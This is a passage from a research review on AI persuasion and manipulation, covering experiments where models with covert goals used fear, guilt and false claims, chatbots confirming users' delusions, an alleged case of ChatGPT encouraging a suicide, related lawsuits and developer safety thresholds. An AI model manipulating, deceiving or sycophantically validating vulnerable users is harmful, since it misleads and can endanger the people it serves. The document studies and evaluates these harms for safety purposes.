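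Each participant was then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative cues. The second talked to a model that had the same covert goal but was instead told not to deceive. The third read information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the AI was compared with another form of persuasion rather than with no persuasion at all.

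Afterwards, participants gave their view again. Those who had started neutral or on the persuader's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who had started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could also make a free commitment, such as signing a petition, and a financial one, such as donating part of a £3 bonus. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

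| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
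| | Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both versions of the AI significantly outperformed the cards on belief and petitions but not on donations. The two versions did not differ significantly. The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where the instruction to manipulate significantly changed only one outcome, the share of people whose belief grew stronger.

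In the health studies, by contrast, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did, and the model with instructions to manipulate flipped more people than either. Manipulation may work better in health, but the difference could also reflect how well the models conversed. Participants rated the model with only a covert goal 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge in the health studies, compared with 4.3 in public policy, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the material in its instructions. The version with instructions to manipulate scored 3.3, so it may have persuaded more people partly because it was better at conversation. The health cards were also written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which readers may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions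 on the finance cards.

Across all three subjects, the two versions of the AI differed significantly on only 3 of the 12 outcomes. The manipulative version had the higher figure on all 12, though in one case by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These results are compatible with the instruction to manipulate having a small effect or none.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In public policy and health, for example, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine all three experimental groups, including the people who read cards, so they show that the samples responded differently to the experiment as a whole but not whether AI manipulation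 works better or worse in India.

### Fear, guilt and blame

For the public policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders, making users doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet responses written with those instructions won over 49% of opponents, compared with 46% for responses written without them. If the cues had accounted for most of the persuasion, the gap between those two rates should have been much wider.

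The two groups' experiences were more alike than those rates suggest. If cues were spread randomly across responses, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one cue about 84% of the time in the first group and 37% in the second. These figures are rough because real cues probably cluster in some conversations, but many people in the second group must have encountered a cue too.

The researchers also found that users tended to change their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They tended to change their beliefs more in conversations where the model disparaged outsiders or sowed doubt about their surroundings. In a conversation about facial recognition, for example, the model might claim that the technology's critics care more about criminals than victims, or that newspapers hide how well it works.

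Akbulut and colleagues did not assign the individual cues at random, so their correlations don't show that guilt backfires or that blame works. A model may use guilt because the person it is talking to is stubborn, and her stubbornness would then explain both the guilt trip and its failure. Similarly, someone who complains about newspapers may prompt the model to agree with her, and may have been easy to persuade anyway. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be flukes, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

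The count of cues is uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on deliberately difficult ones. On a sample of the difficult examples, its agreement with human experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random mistakes make a correlation look weaker than it is, so cues may predict persuasion better than these results suggest. The comparison between the two versions of the AI is more reliable because it depends on the instructions the researchers gave the AI, not on the judging model.

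A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones, such as a cheap fitness tracker that was only available for pre-order and had hardly any reviews. People consulted either a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. In problems about emotions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden goal alone, 41.5% with the tactics as well, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In problems about purchases, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% for the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). At least three quarters of the people in each manipulative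 group still called their assistant helpful.

The list of tactics therefore added little to the effect of the hidden goal. But each group had only about 39 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Sabour and colleagues had also told the assistant without the list to consider each user's vulnerabilities, so it also had some guidance on technique.

### Persuasion by the number of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes language models persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues, and gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other instruction.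 Telling models to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the user added less than half a point.

The number of fact-checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. None of the eight instructions was to use threats or guilt trips, so the experiments don't directly compare facts with manipulation.

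Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations contained an average of 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation in the experiments.

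The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive, which is better evidence.

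The later contest between AI and expert persuaders also suggests that the number of claims matters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

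Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, telling the models to supply facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16 points. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and warnings of future regret, raised them by 24. Several of these tactics resemble the cues on DeepMind's list, which gives some reason to worry about manipulative technique. Still, every instruction worked, and the differences between them were modest. The experiments also found no correlation between how much a condition changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced, so a developer who tests only for changes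 of opinion could miss an effect on behavior.

### Misleading people with true statements

An AI can mislead people with what looks like rational persuasion, because they may not be able to check its factual claims during the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a language model argue for or against it. When allowed to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against. People thought its arguments were better when it promoted the theory. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

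Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the share of plainly false ones from 23% to 6%. The increase in belief also shrank, to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it kept nearly two thirds of its earlier effect, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication adds nothing to persuasion. A likely explanation is that most political issues have plenty of accurate arguments on both sides, so a model gains little by inventing more. Good evidence for a conspiracy theory is harder to find, so a model that can't invent any has less to present.

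A model can mislead people in this way without using any of DeepMind's eight cues, for example by reciting a dozen wrong statistics in a friendly tone, with no threats, guilt or deadlines. But El-Sayed and colleagues classify both misrepresenting information and cherry-picking as manipulative. The eight cues therefore cover only part of what critics of manipulation object to, and a weak link between those cues and persuasion doesn't show that manipulative technique more broadly is unimportant.

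### What a developer can test before release

Someone who thinks bypassing judgement is wrong in itself would already find fault with a model that uses manipulative cues in 8.8% of its responses without being asked. The studies don't weaken that objection, but they do weaken the further argument that removing such cues would prevent most bad outcomes.

Technique has the advantage of being easy for developers to test. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated users, which puts nobody at risk. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the instructions asked for them, in 22.3% when the model had only a covert goal, and in 1.9% when its job was to help the user decide. The first two rates are more than twice as high as in conversations with real people, so simulations are better for comparing versions of a model than for predicting what users will see. The weak link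 between the cues and persuasion may make the cues easier to remove, since a charity or a bank has little to lose by giving them up.

A low count of manipulative cues is less reassuring to those who care about results, because the model may still be very persuasive. Gausen argues that a test of a model's output can detect a persuasive argument but not its effect, which depends on the reader, the setting and how much conversation came before. She recommends randomised trials with people, but these are slow and expensive, so a developer can't easily run one for every update.

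Accuracy is worth checking in the meantime. It may be a poor predictor of how much a conversation will change people's minds, but it affects what they end up believing. A customer who believes a false statement about a withdrawal penalty is more likely to lose money than one who believes a true statement with equal confidence. Developers can also improve accuracy. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories even when instructed to, and people's belief in them fell by 14 points on average. However, checking the facts would not have helped the customer in variant C.

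### Small stakes and single conversations

None of these experiments measured serious harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it. DeepMind's participants risked a few pounds, dollars or rupees on fictional funds and campaigns. The researchers counted a move towards either the steady fund or the risky one as a success if it matched the model's goal. Their figures therefore measure how well the model steered people, whether or not the outcome was bad for them. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to run tests with higher stakes, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

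Each participant also had only one conversation with the model. Guilt may work poorly when used by a stranger in a text chat and much better when used by a companion app that someone has confided in for a year. False urgency could matter more when a real offer seems about to expire.

Both versions of the AI had a covert goal, and no group talked to an AI that argued openly for its side. The nine studies therefore can't separate the effect of hiding the goal from the effect of conversation. Some of the AI's advantage over the cards may come from conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

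### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive study would assign techniques at random and follow people until their decisions had consequences. To avoid exposing anyone to extra risk, researchers could remove manipulation from an assistant already in use instead of adding it to a harmless one. Suppose a bank's assistant sometimes uses false urgency and sometimes gets facts wrong. The bank could leave it unchanged for some customers, filter out manipulative cues for a second group, correct factual errors for a third and do both for a fourth. Every version would have the same sales goal. Human raters who didn't know which version they were reading would check a sample of the conversations.

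A year or two later, the researchers would compare what customers had paid in early withdrawal penalties. They would also tell customers how the assistant had worked and ask whether they stood by their decisions. If 3% of customers normally had to withdraw early, a trial would need about 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. Few laboratories could run a trial that large, but a bank with half a million customers could.

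Another approach is to leave the manipulation in place and point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study of an interface that reveals a model's manipulative tactics to users. The study uses the shift in users' beliefs, rather than their losses, to measure whether the interface protects them, but the bank could add a fifth version of its assistant that gives such warnings.

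If filtering out the cues reduced customers' losses, counting cues would be a reasonable safety test even for people who care only about results. If correcting the facts helped and filtering the cues didn't, those people should focus on accuracy, and the only objection left to the cues would be that they wrong the customer. Either result would apply only to savings until someone repeated the trial in other domains. DeepMind's results for finance and health already differ too much to assume that a finding about bank customers also holds for patients or companion app users.

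## Whether conversations with AI cause the harms blamed on them

The most serious harms that people blame on AI conversations are suicides and delusions, often after months of talking to the same chatbot. Researchers can't study these harms with experiments in which volunteers choose between fictional investment funds. But anyone who judges influence by the harm it does must still show that the person would have been better off with no chatbot, or with a better-behaved one. Evidence about one comparison may be little help with the other.

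### A month of daily conversations

In the most informative trial so far, researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute recruited 3,534 people (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They asked 2,028 of them to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

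The researchers varied how much the model showed relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, simulating emotion and claiming personal experiences. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to this behavior, then added or subtracted that pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to effusive. They randomly assigned which version each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

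The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones among people who talked to the model for a month. The first seven outcomes are on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +7.4 |
| How likeable they found it | +5.4 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
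| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People liked the warmer versions more than the colder ones, but the gap in how engaging they rated them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Meanwhile, people came to want the AI more. Their sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Much of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be a reaction to the study ending.

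Attachment was strongest at a setting halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway to that setting. A company that keeps making its chatbot a little friendlier because users like the change could reach the setting where attachment is strongest without intending to.

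About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a signal of dependency. They calculate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person would show this pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters, the figure was one in 11. The researchers call this the "number needed to harm", but "harm" is a strong word for it. Nobody diagnosed the participants with anything, and a growing gap between ratings of wanting and liking over four weeks is far from addiction.

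Warmer models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, although the lift shrank over the month. They didn't improve emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, because the people who had them did about as well as those who had talked to the AI only once. This last comparison is weaker than the others because people weren't randomly assigned to the month-long study.

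The trial therefore gives good evidence that making a chatbot warmer does little to the average person's mental health within a month. It gives much less evidence about whether people would be better off with no chatbot. It was also too small and short to detect an effect on rare harms such as suicide. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year, so even if the AI had no effect, one would expect 0.014 deaths among 2,028 people in four weeks, or about one death in every seventy such trials.

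Heavy use over a longer period might do more damage, but it is difficult to study because people choose how much they use a chatbot. In an earlier four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 participants, those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more.

### Signs of distress in users' conversations

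Companies can search millions of real conversations for problems too rare to appear in a trial. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) gives the figure as about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

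These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so any service with 800 million users will reach many people who are already in danger. ChatGPT's replies still matter a great deal, because even a small rate of bad ones would reach thousands of vulnerable people every week.

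Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at the replies as well as the users. They had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the model rated "reality distortion potential", meaning how far a conversation could give the user false beliefs. It rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

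AI distorted reality most often by validating what users already thought, and less often by inventing false information. Users mostly sought the validation and built on it, so their beliefs often became more elaborate as the conversation went on. They also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to other conversations. A company that trained its model on these ratings without correcting for this could make the problem worse.

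Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said they regretted it. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never mention it to the chatbot.

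Sharma and colleagues don't claim that Claude caused the distortions, and their data couldn't show that. A man who is sure that his neighbours are spying on him may have been just as sure before he used Claude. Ratings in users' feedback suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who gave feedback may also have changed. The study is better evidence about Claude's behaviour than about its effects on users. It shows that a widely used chatbot sometimes confirmed delusions, which a developer has good reason to fix even before anyone has measured the harm.

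### 108,000 deaths without any effect

By September 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users. At the worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 2,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt.

The true number could be higher or lower, because users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. But the calculation shows why a growing list of deaths can't establish ChatGPT's average effect. Reporters would find grieving families with disturbing transcripts whether ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, causing about 1,080 extra deaths a year, or lowered it by 1%, preventing about as many.

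The cases that become public are also skewed toward harm. A family can find a harmful conversation on a phone after a death, and a lawyer can file it in court. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide may never tell anyone, and has no reason to bring a lawsuit that would make the conversation public.

A transcript can show what happened in one case, regardless of statistics about other users. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes messages from the lawsuit over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. When he indicated early one morning that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT allegedly replied with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well. If the transcript is accurate, ChatGPT encouraged him.

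It is harder to establish whether the chatbot's encouragement affected what the person did. The best evidence would be that the person changed course after the chatbot's reply, for instance by giving up a plan to call his sister. Massachusetts judges had evidence of this kind against Michelle Carter, because Conrad Roy had broken off his suicide attempt before she told him to go back. In many chatbot cases, the person was already moving towards suicide, and the chatbot went along with it.

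### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide earlier that year. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that it had encouraged him to take his own life. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not rule on why Setzer died.

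The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway answered that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage". Her wording leaves the question open, though Courthouse News reported it as a finding that language models are not speech. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The law professor Eric Goldman objects, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that strings of words are obviously speech and that a court could only question who the speaker is.

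Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a defective product, but only for its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for the ideas expressed in the chats. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction also affects what a family has to prove. If the defect is a missing age check, the family needs to show that a check would have kept their child off the app and alive, not just that the messages were cruel.

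No jury considered that question in Garcia's case, because in January 2026 she agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST. The terms were not public at the time, and the defendants had also settled four cases in other states, ABC 17 News reported. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement isn't an admission.

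Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies causing his death. In its answer to the suit, it says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT (summarised in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

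Neither point settles the case. A boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be exactly the person whom a bad reply can kill, but that history also makes it more likely that he would have died anyway. One reply can do serious damage even if a hundred others are sensible, but the referrals make it harder to argue that ChatGPT consistently pushed him towards suicide.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic, and that August it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. These admissions are evidence that the company knew of a danger, but not that the danger caused a particular death.

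Raine's case is now one of twelve against OpenAI that a February 2026 court order brought together in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). No court seems to have ruled on causation in any of these cases by early December.

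On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted or failed to discourage suicide, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

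OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, since a safety claim can be misleading even if nobody has been hurt. If the states win on that ground, the verdict will establish that OpenAI misled consumers, but not how many people ChatGPT harmed.

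### Legal causation and average effects

A court and an epidemiologist can reach different conclusions and both be right, because the court asks why one person died, while the epidemiologist asks whether more people died than otherwise would have.

Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if it was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, though it need not be the only cause. The conduct normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. A company also can't escape liability merely because a user was unusually fragile. This matters in suits such as the one described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, whose plaintiff already had bipolar disorder. His lawyers have to show that ChatGPT made his condition worse, but not that it caused the disorder.

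The harm must also have been foreseeable. Conway accepted, for the purposes of her ruling, that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. OpenAI can hardly deny that suicidal people use ChatGPT, since it has published an estimate of how many do. But that estimate came out months after Adam Raine's death, so his parents have to show what the company knew earlier. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has raised the separate question of whether a company can foresee violence against others.

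Suicide raises a further difficulty, because courts traditionally treated it as a free act that breaks the chain of causation. They made exceptions for defendants such as jailers and hospitals that had custody of the person. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. An AI company could argue that its chatbot resembles those counsellors. Plaintiffs could answer that the company, unlike the church, was selling a product and had designed it to keep users talking.

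Statistics alone can decide an individual case only if the effect is large. Suppose that chatbots raised the suicide rate among some group of users from 9 to 12 per 100,000. That would be a public health disaster, but only 3 in every 12 deaths would be due to chatbots. If nothing else were known about a particular death, there would be a 25% chance that a chatbot caused it, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. The rate would have to more than double, to over 18, before a plaintiff could win on statistics alone. When the effect is smaller, a transcript can make up for the shortfall by providing evidence about the particular user.

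Even if chatbots benefit people on average, some individuals may have valid claims of harm. Suppose that chatbots prevented 5,000 suicides a year and caused 4,000. An epidemiologist might recommend that people keep using them because the average effect would be beneficial. But the families of the 4,000 could still have good legal claims, particularly if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the deaths without losing the benefit. Similarly, a hospital couldn't excuse deaths caused by unwashed instruments by showing that it saves more patients than it kills.

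On the harm view, calling a chatbot hazardous therefore doesn't require proof that it harms users on average. A chatbot that predictably confirms some users' delusions is a hazard to those users. The average effect matters more for deciding whether to restrict chatbots altogether. The standard in the EU's ban on manipulative AI is between these two, because it depends on whether significant harm is reasonably likely.

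### Evidence of benefit

There is also some evidence that talking to AI can help people. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average in those who used Therabot, much more than in those who waited. This is a large effect, but part of it may come from expecting to be helped, which people on a waiting list don't. Clinicians also helped develop Therabot, and staff monitored what it wrote.

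The evidence for general-purpose companions is weaker. In a 2024 study, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those 30 students deserve to be taken as seriously as the families who are suing, but their reports have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody knows how the students would have fared without the app.

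These findings are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who tested a general-purpose model on a broad sample of adults, many of whom had no problem for it to treat. A chatbot designed to treat depression may help depressed people even if a friendly one does nothing for the average user and harms a few. So the Therabot results don't show that a companion app is good for its users when its maker wants them to keep talking.

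### Data that would settle the question

A trial could measure the effect on suicide directly, but it would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 10.8 deaths per 100,000 in a year, researchers would need about 4.8 million people in each group. Suicide attempts are perhaps twenty times as common as deaths, so a trial that counted attempts would need about 240,000 people per group.

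Only the companies have that many users, and they already compare versions of their products on millions of people. When OpenAI develops a less sycophantic model, it could release it to a random half of consenting users a few months before the rest. Independent researchers could then link the two groups to hospital and death records without showing the company anyone's medical history. This would be ethical as long as nobody got a model worse than the current one. Comparing the groups would show whether the less sycophantic model prevents harm, which is the most useful thing for a developer to know, but not whether people would do better with no chatbot.

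Bans let researchers compare users who lost access to AI chats with similar users who kept it. Character.AI has stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. If such chats increase self-harm among teenagers on average, self-harm among its 17-year-old users should have fallen relative to its 18-year-old users after the ban. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would make the effect harder to detect, so researchers would need to know how many did.

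To learn which replies are dangerous, researchers could compare the transcripts of people who died with those of people who had similar histories, also told a chatbot that they were suicidal, and survived. Suppose the chatbot expressed approval in 6% of the first group's transcripts and 2% of the second's. The approval might have caused some of the deaths, or the people most determined to die might have been better at getting the chatbot to approve. Looking at what each person wrote just before and after the reply could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need complete conversations, including those of people whose families never sued, and at present they would have to get them from the companies or the families.

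## How large an effect must be, and what the election evidence shows

A developer has good reason to fix a chatbot that talks even one user into suicide, whatever the chatbot does for everyone else. But changing one user's vote will almost certainly not change who wins an election, so people who worry about AI and elections have to say how many votes a system must be able to change before it counts as dangerous. Some people think the rules for advanced AI should treat influence alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks only if it could do severe harm on a large scale.

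### Thresholds at Google and in the EU

Large AI developers publish policies naming the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes such a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google puts no figure on "substantially" or "severe", and calls the threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

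Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the threshold in September. It covers people who misuse a model, so a model that manipulates its users unprompted falls outside it. Before releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends protecting such a model from theft as strongly as one that could help someone build a chemical weapon. It advises against costlier protection because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself.

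Google may also take into account that rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes some sense for a single release, but it is troubling when the risk is persuasion. If every company's chatbot could swing an election, each company could argue that its own added little to the danger.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out safety rules that developers of the most advanced models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It singles out four risks, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model might therefore be hazardous even if it misled only one person, such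 as a central banker.

The Code doesn't specify how many people a model must influence, or by how much. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) welcomed the Code's references to manipulation and democratic processes but found them too vague to capture the risks to elections. Companies that signed the Code also seem unsure. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which their taskforce discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

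### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI used to define the most serious level of persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act on a belief "against their natural interest". The definition appeared in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in a critique of the second version (thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). A model that could win over one voter in twenty would fall far short of this threshold, although it could decide most close elections.

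In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion altogether from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

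Persuasion meets some of the criteria. Researchers can measure it in randomised trials. "Net new" includes outcomes that were previously impossible at the same cost, so a chatbot that persuades better than a professional canvasser for a few pence probably qualifies. Severity is harder to establish, because electing the wrong candidate doesn't by itself kill thousands of people, and nobody can put a monetary value on the harm. It is also debatable whether the harm is irremediable, since voters can remove the winner a few years later if the winner holds another fair election.

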